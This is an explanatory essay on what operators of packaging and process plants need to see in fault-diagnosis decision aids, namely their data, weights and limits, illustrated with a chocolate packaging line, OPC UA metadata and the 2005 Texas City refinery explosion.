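# What operators need to see in decision aids for industrial fault diagnosis: data, weights and limits

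## Fault diagnosis on a production line and the aids that support it

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a machine or process has left its intended state. On a production line, it starts when the line stops or makes defective products. The operator, who runs the machine and deals with its faults during production, is the first person responsible for diagnosis. A decision aid is software that suggests a cause or a remedy and leaves the decision to the operator.

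In fault diagnosis, the fault is the unwanted state, the symptom is what somebody observes, and the cause is what somebody has to correct. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2019) describes a yoghurt plant where cardboard trays kept falling off a conveyor. The operators stopped the machines, cleared up and restarted, but seven minutes later trays fell again. At shift handover one operator recognised the problem and wiped the belt with a wet sponge, and no tray fell for the rest of the shift. Dust from the cardboard had made the belt slippery, so trays that should have turned through 90 degrees turned through perhaps 85 and tipped over in the next section. No designer could have foreseen the need for a dust sensor. Clearing away the trays had removed only the symptom, while wiping the belt removed the cause.

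Stoppages can take up a large part of the working day. *Kooperative Störungsdiagnose durch Bediener und Assistenzsystem für Verarbeitungsanlagen* (Oehm, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for plants that make and package mass goods such as food, drinks and medicines. A fault stopped the plant about every 4.5 minutes on average, and operators cleared 70% of the faults in under two minutes. Unplanned stops commonly took about 35% of the time, and planned stops for retooling and cleaning took another 20%, which left about 45% for making good product. In an eight-hour shift, that is 216 minutes of production. If the 4.5 minutes count only running time, the shift has about 48 unplanned stoppages, averaging three and a half minutes each. Since 70% of them last less than two minutes, the other 30% must average more than seven.

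Müller and Oehm attribute the 4.5-minute interval between faults to dairy packaging machines early in their life, when faults are frequent. For comparison, they cite a juice bottling plant that ran 748 minutes between faults. Chocolate packaging seems closer to the dairy case. Fraunhofer's *Self learning assistance system for efficient processes* (2018) gives the example of a machine that wraps chocolate bars and stops briefly about every five minutes. *Dialogue-driven assistance system for fault diagnosis and correction in cyber-physical production systems*, a Fraunhofer IVV project on food packaging that ran from 2017 to 2020, contrasts a technical efficiency of over 95% with an overall equipment efficiency of 60 to 90% in everyday production, and attributes the gap to short, recurring stops.

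### What operators perceive and sensors miss

How much an operator can contribute to a diagnosis depends on the kind of plant. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, transform shapeless material inside closed vessels. Their operators mostly sit in a control room and infer the state of the process from too many readings and alarms. Discrete processing plants form, fill and wrap separate objects, often in the open. Their operators stand beside the machine and can see or feel defects, such as a squashed or soft praline, but they have few sensor readings and usually know only their own section of the line. Humidity and temperature in the production hall also affect discrete products in ways nobody has fully modelled.

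Müller and Oehm concede that their account of operators' tasks in discrete processing is somewhat speculative, since it draws on informal company visits and talks with experts. *Diagnosing Faults in Different Technical Systems* (2023), an interview study with four experts on packaging machines and five on cars, supports much of it. The packaging experts said their main source of information was direct observation of the running machine. They rated the machines' ability to diagnose themselves as low and said that explicit reference values rarely exist. The authors acknowledge that four experts are too few to represent the industry.

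Control room operators can sometimes learn more by inspecting the equipment than by reading the display. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a cheese dairy in Israel where operators are supposed to respond to a certain alert by flushing a milk container with detergent. If a faulty sensor triggered the alert and the container still holds milk, flushing ruins the milk. It usually takes about five minutes for green-tinted product to come off the line and for somebody to notice. The operator could have taken a short walk to the container and looked inside before flushing it. This is called cross-checking, which means comparing an aid's output with other evidence before acting on it.

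Oehm and colleagues give two reasons why plants of this kind cannot yet run without operators. Sensors do not capture all the material and process properties that matter, and in some cases cannot. Most faults are also unpredictable in theory, so neither the machine's design nor its manual covers them. Diagnosing them therefore depends on experience, which plants lose at every shift change and whenever a seasonal worker leaves. Müller and Oehm cite evidence that plants benefit from giving operators more to do. In one study of computer-controlled machine tools, a wider range of tasks for operators was associated with a fall in downtime from 150 to 26 minutes per shift.

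### A chocolate packaging line

*Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) examines fault diagnosis on a line that packages chocolate bars. A moulding unit casts the bars. They then pass through a cooler, may wait in a buffer, and travel over several conveyor belts into the packaging machine. Some bars arrive skewed, and some break. Several causes can produce these symptoms, including the following four.

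| Possible cause | How it skews or breaks bars | What the operator can go by |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow bottoms | The bar has too little contact with the belt and slips out of line | The shape of the bars |
| Soiled conveyor belt | Melted chocolate gives the belt too much grip, which pulls bars askew where two belts meet | The belt itself, and the trend of the motor current |
| Lost vacuum | Suction no longer holds the bar against the belt, for instance because a filter has clogged | A check of the vacuum suction |
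| Filling at the wrong temperature | Filling and coating differ in temperature, and the tension between them cracks the bar | No measurement exists |

A cue is one piece of information that counts for or against a possible cause. For example, a high motor current is a cue for a soiled belt. Cues can conflict, as when the bars have hollow bottoms and the motor current is high. They can also arrive late, as when a change in the moulding unit shows in the bars only after about an hour.

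The cause of a fault may lie outside the machine where it appears. In a scenario from *Diagnosing Faults in Different Technical Systems*, marzipan-filled bars come out of the packaging machine broken, and none of the evidence used in the diagnosis comes from a sensor on that machine. The diagnostician looks for a pattern in the breakages and finds none, inspects the part of the machine that caused such trouble before, and pushes a bar through by hand to feel the strain on it. The diagnostician then examines the incoming bars and finds fine cracks, after which the production staff report deviations in earlier steps.

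Symptoms can remain ambiguous even with better software. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) presents an automated method and tests it on simulated conveyors with incorrect speed calibration. Choosing among 1,444 possible combinations of component and fault, the method identified the right conveyor in 12 of 15 cases. It determined both the conveyor and the type of fault in only four, because a calibration fault produces the same symptoms as a motor fault. Someone has to supply another cue to tell the two apart.

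### How the aids reach a suggestion

In a rule-based aid, an expert writes down links of the form "if these conditions hold, consider this cause", and the software checks which conditions currently hold. For example, if a buffer feeds only the last of four parallel packaging machines, a rule can exclude chocolate that has warmed in the buffer as a cause of trouble on the other three. Müller and colleagues propose drawing such conclusions from an ontology, a formal map of which parts, materials and process steps affect which others. Writing an ontology takes a lot of expert time, which *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce, using a small mixing and bottling plant as its case study. Rules are easy to read, but they cover only situations that somebody foresaw.

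**Statistical process monitoring.** Here the software learns the normal range of each measurement and flags departures from it. If a conveyor motor normally draws 2.0 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual limits lie three standard deviations out, at 1.7 and 2.3. A normally distributed current crosses them by chance about once in 370 readings. Multivariate versions also catch unusual combinations. Let z₁ and z₂ be the deviations of machine speed and motor current from their means, in standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation. The distance from normal is then

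T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, T² is 4.4 when speed and current are both two standard deviations above their means. This is well under the limit of about 11.8, which chance variation exceeds as rarely as it exceeds the limit for a single reading. If speed is two standard deviations above its mean and current is two below, T² is 40, although neither reading would raise an alarm alone. The method detects that something has changed, but a person or another kind of aid must find the cause.

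A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with which fault. In the simplest form, it multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the products for each candidate fault and suggests the fault with the highest sum. Training sets the weights. Examples of faults are scarce on a real line, so *Machine learning-based approach for online fault Diagnosis of Discrete Event System* (2022) takes them from a digital twin, a simulation of a station that handles six-packs. The study injected faults such as a sensor stuck on or off, recorded the signals over several cycles, and defined one class for normal behaviour and six for faults. An ordinary classifier trained on these seven classes will label any new kind of fault as one of the six known faults or as normal behaviour.

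Some aids use case-based reasoning, which stores past faults with their remedies and retrieves those most like the present situation. Suppose an aid compares cases on temperature (weight 3), motor current (weight 2) and chocolate type (weight 1), and scores each case by adding the weights of its matching features and dividing by the total weight of 6. Case A, which ended with a change to the cooling, matches on temperature and chocolate type and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Case B, which ended with a cleaned belt, matches on motor current and chocolate type and scores 3/6, or 0.50, so the aid lists Case A first.

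Older systems relied on operators to describe faults, which worked badly because they describe the same fault differently. In an example from Fraunhofer, one person files a crushed yoghurt pot under "belt" and the next searches for "container". MADDOX, an aid from the Fraunhofer spin-off Peerox, matches patterns in pressure curves, temperatures, light-sensor signals and error codes with cards on which employees have recorded faults and solutions. The operator confirms or rejects the suggested card, and the software adjusts its later suggestions. In 2016, Oehm and colleagues proposed a fuller dialogue in which the aid offers a first diagnosis from sensor patterns, the operator corrects it or adds observations, and the two narrow it down together. Their first experiment, with 40 students, tested only how to present stored cases.

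**Assistants built on language models.** A language model generates text in reply to questions in ordinary words. It has no access to the machine on its own, so developers give it manuals to consult or functions that fetch live data. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) connects a model to a spray-coating machine through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging machine data along with descriptions of what the data mean. The assistant in *Yantra AI* (2025) passes on the output of separate models for fault detection and maintenance planning. It answered in 1.5 seconds on average, but gave incomplete answers when a question combined machine health with energy trends. It ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model may well handle such questions, but it would still lack any readings that the plant does not take.

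These aids are at very different stages of use. Alarms for known faults are ordinary equipment on packaging machines, and control charts have been routine in quality control for decades. Case retrieval had reached at least one working plant by March 2022, when Fraunhofer reported that Bayer was using MADDOX for pharmaceutical packaging in Leverkusen. The language-model assistants of 2025 and 2026 look more like trials. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), for example, reports that developers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had three staff members rate their equipment-manual assistant's answers to six prompts, two of them about troubleshooting. The 2026 work on conveyors and on cause-effect rules is also research, and the conveyor work was tested in simulation. These examples don't show how many lines use each kind of aid today.

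### Four requirements for the operator's judgement

Every kind of aid gives the operator a suggestion to accept or reject. To find out what operators need to make that decision, Müller and colleagues reviewed psychological research on how people sample and combine information, categorise situations and reason about causes. They derived 124 support strategies from this research. Four of these, all in their table on combining information, concern what a suggestion is based on.

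The authors did not test the strategies on a production line. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments used tasks much simpler than running a plant, and that the results may not apply to one. They defend the approach because watching operators at work reveals only how they cope with current technology, and people often cannot imagine help they have never had. The four requirements are therefore best read as reasoned proposals.

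Müller and colleagues start with evidence that favours algorithms, a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which formal rules for combining information were on average 10% more accurate than human judgement. Those studies dealt with human health and behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence about packaging machines. Müller and colleagues also note that an algorithm can be accurate only with suitable data. This condition is more relevant to production, where some states of the process are known only to the operator.

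Decision aids therefore need to show the algorithm's data and procedure, so that operators can evaluate completeness and appropriateness. Completeness means that the aid considered everything relevant to the diagnosis. Appropriateness means that its way of combining the data suits the present situation. An aid with no reading for the filling temperature is incomplete whenever the filling is to blame, however good its method. An aid with every relevant reading can still be inappropriate, for instance if it weights temperature as for milk chocolate while the line is running dark chocolate, which soils the belts less. The paper's example is a message that an image-processing algorithm attended to the surface of a casting mould when it judged the mould faulty. Showing this information is part of transparency, which means that users can see what the aid used, how it reached its output and where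 it is unreliable.

Operators should also be able to include or exclude cues, change their weights, and see how the result changes. In the retrieval example above, an operator who knows that temperature matters little today might lower its weight from 3 to 1. The total weight falls to 4, case A drops to 0.50, case B rises to 0.75, and the cleaned belt moves to the top of the list. Such changes add the operator's knowledge to the calculation while keeping the rest of it, but they can also add the operator's mistakes. The requirement comes with no evidence on which would have the larger effect.

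The aid must also name the important factors that its algorithm cannot consider. The paper's sample message mentions the temperature of the filling, which nobody can measure, and air moisture, whose specific effects are unknown. A better sensor might solve the first problem but not the second, because nobody would know what the moisture reading implies.

Finally, the aid should make the predictive power of cues explicit, that is, how far the presence of a cue changes the probability of what it is supposed to indicate. The paper's invented sample messages contain enough numbers for an illustration. Suppose that skewed bars occur in 5% of situations, and that hollow bottoms are present in 25% of the situations with this fault and in 18% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault once someone has found hollow bottoms is

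(0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.18 × 0.95) ≈ 0.068.

It rises from 5% to just under 7%. An operator who checks for hollow bottoms only after a stoppage will find them a quarter of the time and may easily take them for the cause, without having seen how common they are when the line runs well.

The same table also contains advice that conflicts with this. Under high time pressure, Müller and colleagues want the aid to combine more of the information itself. It would turn four cues (a warm moulding unit, a long wait in the buffer, high motor currents and milk chocolate) into a single message that the conveyor belt may need cleaning. An operator can act on that message within a two-minute stop, but cannot judge it without access to the four cues.

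## What transparency means here and the argument for it

A decision aid is transparent if its users can see what data it used, how it reached its output and where it is unreliable. The same aid may therefore be transparent to an engineer who has the source code but opaque to the operator at the machine.

Researchers define transparency differently. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines it as a quality of the interface that helps an operator understand an automated agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. A review from DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, cites that report but defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what the agent does and intends. The choice affects what an experiment can show, because an aid that is transparent in the review's sense informs its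 users by definition. Treating transparency as a property of the aid lets researchers measure how often a transparent aid fails because the operator ignores or misreads the display.

The line between transparency and explanation is also unclear. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, treat explainable AI and automation transparency as the same thing. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI* criticizes the field for having no agreed definitions of such terms or of how they relate. The differences matter to operators because an aid can come with explanations, a simple model and a thick manual and still not show what they need to make the decision.

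### Explanations, readable models and documentation

An explanation gives reasons for one output. For the aid that ranks past cases by temperature, motor current and chocolate type, an explanation might be that case A comes first because its temperature and chocolate type match the present ones. This is correct, but it leaves out that the aid has no reading for the filling temperature. Transparency also covers facts like this, which hold whatever the aid suggests. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) also points out that many explanations of complex models come from a separate method that only approximates the model's reasoning, so the explanation can be wrong even when the model is right.

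Some models are simple enough to read directly. Anyone who knows the retrieval aid's three weights can recompute the score of case A. But the operator can do so only if the screen shows the weights, and a formula with three factors doesn't show that a fourth is missing. A linear model uses only multiplication and addition, but as Fok and Weld note, nobody can check the output of a large one by reading its weights. A neural network that nobody can read may still be partly transparent, because the screen can list the sensors that feed it, flag one that has failed, and warn that its training data included no dark chocolate.

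Technical documentation describes the aid in general, usually for engineers, buyers or auditors. It may well contain everything the operator needs, such as a note that a certain temperature sensor drifts on hot days, but nobody will look it up during a two-minute stop. A transparent aid would show the note on a hot day, next to a suggestion that relies on that sensor.

### Three levels of information

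Chen and colleagues sort the information an operator might need into three levels, adapted from Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues designed their model for robots and unmanned vehicles that act on their own, so it needs slight changes to fit an aid that only makes suggestions. The messages below are invented for the chocolate line.

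| Level | Content | Message on the chocolate line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Bars are arriving skewed. Suggested action: clean the second conveyor belt." |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Motor current is high and the bars waited 40 minutes in the buffer. Cleaning requires a stop." |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | "Cleaning takes two minutes. It ended the skewing in 7 of 10 similar cases." |

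Unlike the stages in Endsley's theory, the levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, showing only the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. That seems reasonable for wiping a belt, which does little harm if the suggestion is wrong, but less so for flushing a container that may still hold milk.

The model draws on work by Lee and See, who traced trust in automation to its purpose, process and performance. Process includes whether the algorithm is appropriate for the task, which is close to Müller and colleagues' requirement that decision aids be appropriate. Completeness fits the model less well. Level 2 covers the constraints that the agent considered, and level 3 covers the uncertainty of its predictions. Neither expressly covers factors that the agent could not consider, so a designer could follow all three levels without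 mentioning the filling temperature.

For Chen and colleagues, the goal of transparency is calibrated trust, which means that a person's trust in an aid matches what the aid can do. They expect trust to fall when the display reveals that the aid is unreliable, so transparency is not a means of making people trust an aid more.

### Understanding the algorithm and understanding the process

An operator can understand exactly how an aid reached its output and still not understand the fault. Researchers in Dresden address these two kinds of understanding in separate projects. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* lists the aim of one, XAI-Dia, as understanding the algorithm instead of the process. Its neural network inspects pictures of chocolate bars, and an added method highlights the areas the network used. DFG's *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault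 diagnosis*, the German research funder's description of the project, extends the idea to process data by showing participants which parameters from the previous production step the model used. Another project, MoCa-Dia, aims at understanding the production process. Experts draw diagrams of causes and effects along the line, and the aid shows these diagrams to the operator.

*Improving Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Lambert, 2025), a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center, makes a similar distinction for software that detects anomalies in sensor data. Explaining the detector means finding the variables that influenced its output. Root cause analysis means finding out why the anomaly arose, and the cause may lie outside the stretch of data that the detector flagged. On the chocolate line, the cause may be a change in the moulding unit an hour earlier, which even a perfect explanation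 of why the detector flagged the last five minutes might not include.

A seasonal worker might see that the aid suggests a soiled belt mainly because the motor current is high. The worker understands the algorithm but cannot tell whether the suggestion makes sense without knowing that melted chocolate increases the belt's grip, or what else might raise the current.

An experienced operator may have the opposite problem. Suppose the aid gives a soiled belt a probability of 60%, and the operator knows that the line is running dark chocolate, which halves the odds of a soiled belt independently of the other cues. If the aid had no information about the chocolate type, the operator should correct its odds from 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. If the aid had already included the chocolate type, 60% is right, and the correction would count the same fact twice. Even an experienced operator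 cannot tell which case applies without information about the aid's data.

Knowledge of the process is also hard to convey on a screen. In *Complex causal diagrams of faults*, Schmidt, Klausing and colleagues gave participants a diagram of chocolate production with 88 variables and asked them to find possible causes of faults. They identified most of the causal relations correctly but often missed long chains and indirect paths, and about a third could not work out the general principles behind the faults. Real faults often spread along such chains. For example, warm chocolate soils a belt, the belt pulls bars askew, and the skewed bars break further on.

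### The argument in five premises

The case for showing operators the basis of a suggestion rests on five claims:

1. The aid is sometimes wrong because of the data it received or the way it combined them.
2. Operators know relevant things that are missing from the aid's data.
3. Seeing the aid's data, weights and limits lets operators recognise such cases.
4. They then check or override the suggestion in the right cases.
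5. The gain exceeds the cost in time and attention.

Each claim narrows the set of faults in which transparency can help. Suppose an aid makes 100 suggestions and 20 are wrong, 16 of them because of its data or method. If operators have the missing knowledge in half of those 16 cases, 8 remain. If the display lets them recognise half of the 8, and they then find the right cause in three cases out of four, transparency has led to three corrected diagnoses in a hundred. Reading the display for ten seconds at each of the 100 stops would take nearly 17 minutes, so each correction would have to save more than five and a half minutes to make up for it. That is longer than a typical stoppage, although a correct diagnosis can also prevent a fault that would otherwise recur all shift. The gain would be smaller still if operators mistakenly overrode some correct suggestions.

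**Errors in data and method.** Few people dispute that decision aids are sometimes wrong. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a current system for chemical plants in which a language model receives statistical deviations from normal operation, active alarms, pump states and trends. The model ranks possible faults and lists the evidence for and against each. The paper still treats the diagnosis as an inference and warns that an incorrect or incomplete one can affect which interventions the planning stage considers. The model is also limited to a catalogue of faults, so it cannot name one that nobody entered.

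The premise is also that some errors come from the aid's data or method. In the Israeli cheese dairy, a faulty sensor could trigger an alert about a container that still held milk. Relevant data can also be missing. The state of the packaging material often matters, but Müller and colleagues list it among data that plants cannot measure at all, or cannot measure on the running line or at a reasonable price. In one of their sample messages, an aid has 311 measurements for milk chocolate and only 17 for caramel chocolate. If its method treats both sets as equally representative, its conclusions about caramel will be less reliable than they look.

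A more capable model might handle the 17 measurements better, but it could not supply the state of the packaging material. Other errors have no visible basis. Fok and Weld observe that people have nothing to check if an aid's errors are random rather than systematic. The premise is therefore true, but these examples don't show what share of wrong diagnoses it covers.

The operator who wiped dust off the yoghurt plant's conveyor knew something that no sensor supplied. The packaging experts' reliance on watching the running machine as their main source of information suggests that such knowledge is common. People can also notice when the usual rules stop applying. Müller and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people adapted surprisingly well as one cue lost its predictive power and another gained it.

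However, operators' knowledge also has gaps. DFG's *Modellieren und Visualisieren von Kausalbeziehungen in Prozessketten*, the funder's description of MoCa-Dia, starts from the observation that many faults in processing and packaging originate in earlier production steps, and that operators often do not know of these causes. Operators may also be sure of things that are false. Müller and colleagues give the example of people who think a turning wheel squashes the chocolate bars, when the damage happens earlier, in the injection unit, and only becomes visible at the wheel. An operator with this belief might confidently override a correct suggestion. The premise is strongest for things that operators can see or feel at their own machine and weakest for events upstream, where an aid connected to the moulding unit may have better information.

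### If formulas beat judgement

Perhaps operators should simply follow the aid. The best evidence for this is a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000), which found that formal rules were on average 10% more accurate than human judgement. People usually believe their own judgement is better, because they expect their experience to help them weigh the cues. If it doesn't, a display that encourages operators to second-guess the aid will lower accuracy.

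Müller and colleagues add that people do especially badly in noisy or very complex environments, where they miss weak regularities, and in highly predictable ones, where their attention lapses. A packaging line can present both conditions, with thousands of noisy readings and hours of routine running.

They reply that an algorithm still needs suitable data. An average over 136 studies cannot show what happens when the formula never receives the decisive cue. A later meta-analysis found that the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information.

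Medical diagnosis is a closer comparison than prediction in general, and formal rules largely lose their advantage there. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and clinicians' judgement. The rules were rarely superior. They reduced the proportion of missed diagnoses in only two comparisons, where they also produced more false positives. These results weaken the objection, but they don't show that overriding a rule improves diagnosis, because the studies didn't compare clinicians with and without a rule to consult.

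The reply also has a weakness. In some studies of clinical prediction, clinicians could collect whatever information they preferred and statistical models still did better, so people with extra knowledge do not necessarily use it well.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the missing data. Suppose that when the cause shows in the aid's data, the aid finds it 80% of the time and the operator 70%. When the cause does not show in the data, the aid never finds it and the operator finds it half the time. Let u be the share of faults with such a hidden cause. Aid and operator are equally accurate overall when

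0.8(1 − u) = 0.7(1 − u) + 0.5u,

which gives u = 1/6. Both then find the right cause in two thirds of all faults. With a smaller share of hidden causes the plant would do better to follow the aid every time, and with a larger share it would do better to ignore it. An operator who could always tell the two situations apart, and followed the aid only when its data covered the cause, would be right 75% of the time.

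The meta-analysis is a good argument against overriding the aid on a general feeling of knowing better, but a much weaker one when the aid's data lack a specific, relevant fact. The whole gain from 67% to 75% depends on recognising when such a fact is missing.

### Whether seeing the basis reveals the error

The main objection to the third premise is that an aid can reach a wrong conclusion for reasons that look good. Critics of the fourth object that showing reasons on a screen can make people more likely to accept a suggestion, whether or not it is correct. An objection to the fifth is that operators have to do the reading at every stop but benefit from it at only a few.

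Fok and Weld have developed the first of these objections into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their model case, an aid draws a proposed path from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Finding a path may take a long time, but following the drawn one takes seconds, so the person can catch the aid's mistakes without solving every maze. Even a poor aid is useful when people can verify its answers this easily. In another example, an aid is right only 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the aid, and one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

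Most explanations, such as a list of influential factors, describe how the model reached its answer without establishing whether the answer is right. For example, a high motor current is a good reason to suspect a soiled belt, even when the filling is the actual cause. An aid can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. The operator may then reject the answer, or else has to diagnose the fault from scratch and saves no time.

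To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the aid together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear gain of this kind from the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when they already had the published results. The tasks included predicting income, judging reviews and answering trivia questions, and none involved a faulty machine.

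Unlike in many of those tasks, the operator of a machine can often go and look. If the aid suggests a soiled belt, a glance at the belt may confirm or rule out the fault, and knowing how much weight the aid gave the motor current adds little. The theory therefore favours displays that tell the operator what to check. *OperAItor* builds this into its design by prompting the language model for checks that would distinguish between the candidate faults. However, no such check exists for the temperature of the filling.

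Even so, information about an aid can help in ways other than verification. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The photographers do this without verifying the camera's setting, because they know the conditions in which it tends to fail and recognise that they are in them. An operator can use the same reasoning if they know that the aid has no reading for the filling temperature and have just heard that the filling unit had trouble an hour ago.

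## Showing which data the aid used

To check whether an aid considered everything relevant, an operator first needs to know which data it used, and signal names alone are too ambiguous. On the chocolate packaging line, "temperature" could mean the temperature in the end cooler, the buffer or the packaging machine, and each matters for different faults. Even a short distance along the belt can matter. In a sample message by Müller and colleagues, skewed bars predict a certain fault if they are after a stopper, but not if they are before it.

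The display therefore needs to give several facts about each reading. The table shows what these might look like, with invented messages.

| Fact | Message on the chocolate line | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Temperature in the end cooler of the moulding unit" | The operator takes it for the temperature of the packaging machine |
| Time | "Measured at 10:05, when these bars passed" | The aid has matched the bars with the wrong reading |
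| Sensor state | "Motor current: sensor fault" | The aid treats a false reading as a real one |
| Range | "40 °C, the highest value this sensor can give" | The true temperature may be higher |
| Missing values | "No motor current since 9:40" | The aid has dismissed a soiled belt without evidence |

The right reading is sometimes an older one. Changes in the moulding unit take about an hour to show at the packaging machine, so if bars break there at 11:05, the relevant cooler temperature is from 10:05. A reading from 11:04 applies to bars that have not arrived yet. If the broken bars also spent an extra 40 minutes in the buffer, the relevant reading is from 9:25. The motor current reading, however, should be only seconds old, because it concerns the belt that the bars are on now.

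Missing values are harder to display, because software can report a gap only if somebody has defined what data it should receive. Müller and colleagues propose using an ontology for this. If the ontology links the state of the packaging material to a fault and no data on that state exist, the software can show the operator that they are missing. Some gaps are permanent because the plant has no sensor, but others last only until a broken connection is restored. Temporary gaps are easy to overlook if the software fills them with the last known value. For example, if it keeps showing a normal motor current of 2.0 amperes after the sensor has dropped out, a soiled belt will appear clean.

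### How OPC UA attaches these facts to a value

In an older control system, a reading may arrive as a bare number, and a programmer has to know that it stands for the temperature in a particular cooler. OPC UA, the standard for exchanging machine data and its meaning, lets the device send a description too. According to the data access specification from the OPC Foundation, the industry body behind the standard, this description can include the measurement's unit, its precision, a text on how the device calculated the value, and a status that reflects its quality. Other parts of the standard provide for timestamps.

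A sensor also has two ranges, the values it can return and the values likely in normal operation. Suppose a sensor can measure motor currents from 0 to 10 amperes, and the current normally lies between 1.7 and 2.3 amperes. A reading of 2.6 amperes is unusual but possible, and may indicate a dirty belt. A reading of 12 amperes indicates a problem with the signal, because the sensor can't measure a current that high. An aid that uses only the normal range might treat both readings as evidence about the belt.

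Most of this information is optional, so a plant can buy machines that comply with OPC UA and still lack what its operators need. The basic type for measurements requires none of it, and stricter types require the unit, the normal range or both. The specification strongly recommends stating the instrument's range but does not require it. Without that range, receiving software commonly assumes that any value the data format can hold is possible. For a 16-bit integer this means anything from −32,768 to 32,767, so hardly any broken sensor would look out of range.

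Missing units can cause serious failures. An OPC Foundation text for an earlier version of the standard gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which crashed in 1999. The navigation software expected values in newton seconds, but the company that built the orbiter supplied them in pound-force seconds, a unit about 4.4 times as large. The standard also requires the device to set a flag if an engineer changes the unit or the normal range, for example when the line switches to dark chocolate. Receiving software should then reread the description before using the value.

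The age of a reading can still be misleading. To reduce network traffic, software can set a device to report a value only when its status changes or the value moves by more than a set amount. A temperature reading that arrived 20 minutes ago may be out of date, or the temperature may have stayed steady. A useful display would distinguish a steady reading from a lost connection.

Older lines often lack such descriptions because their machines communicate over fieldbuses, industrial networks that came before OPC UA. According to Müller and colleagues, many fieldbuses can transmit data in real time but have no standard way of describing what the data mean, and machines from different manufacturers cannot easily exchange data. Engineers have combined such data for decades, but the main obstacle was the cost of programming the connections separately for each plant.

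Plants can add some of the missing information. For example, engineers can attach a rotation angle sensor to an old packaging machine and use a model of the machine to work out where each part was when the fault occurred. If the injector wasn't touching the bar at that moment, it cannot have broken the bar. IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2025), the current international edition of the data access standard, also contains rules for connecting older OPC servers, but such a connection can pass on only the descriptions that someone has already entered.

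OPC UA alone is also too slow for some machines, such as a packaging machine that may handle 2,300 sweets a minute, or one every 26 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues suggest combining it with time-sensitive networking, which guarantees when data arrive. An algorithm that examines every sweet may need readings at that rate, though operators don't.

### A plausible reading at Texas City

A reading can be wrong even when it is current, in range and correctly labelled. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces it to a distillation tower that operators unknowingly overfilled with flammable liquid while restarting it after maintenance. The tower's level sensor was giving a false reading. The operators were not using a decision aid, but any aid connected to that sensor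 would have received the same reading.

The control board operator resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. For the next three hours, the displayed level fell while the actual level rose.

| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (8.7 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

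Liquid reached the top and spilled over at 13:14, and the vapour exploded about six minutes later. The operator had believed the display because the level usually dropped as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had been on since the night, but operators expected it because they routinely filled the tower past its limit. A second, independent alarm never sounded, which seemed to confirm that the level was falling.

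The sensor worked by buoyancy. A solid body hung in the liquid near the bottom of the tower, and the sensor measured how strongly the liquid pushed it up. Once liquid covered the body completely, a further rise made no difference, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. AFPM, a US refining industry association, warns that such instruments become less accurate the further the density departs from the one used in calibration. Tests after the explosion found that the submerged sensor would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. For other liquids, the reading was roughly

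100% × density / 0.705.

At about 300 °F (149 °C), the liquid in the tower had a density of 0.55, which gives a reading of 78%. The reading had fallen because the liquid was heating up. The data sheet for calibrating the sensor dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and the technicians had no access to it.

Listing the input would not have exposed this. An entry such as "Level 78%, bottom of tower, measured at 13:04, within range" might even have made the operator more confident. OPC UA would not have helped by itself either, because a device can still use it to send an outdated calibration value.

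The maintenance record would have been more useful. Staff had reported before the startup that the sensor was inaccurate, and supervisors had postponed the repair because the schedule left too little time. With a note about this beside the reading, the operator could have known not to rely on it. But the note would not have shown the true level, and the glass for checking it by eye had been too dirty to read for years.

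The display could also have shown that the sensor covered only a five-foot span within the lowest nine feet of the tower. The reading was 97% when the startup resumed, so knowing the span would have given operators good reason to ask how much liquid was above the sensor. At 78%, the level seemed to be back inside the span.

Software that compared the two level instruments could have revealed a fault ten hours before the explosion. The independent alarm should have sounded at about 78%, but it did not sound even when the night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%, so at least one of the instruments had to be wrong. The operators could not easily notice this themselves because nobody had told them at what level the independent alarm should sound.

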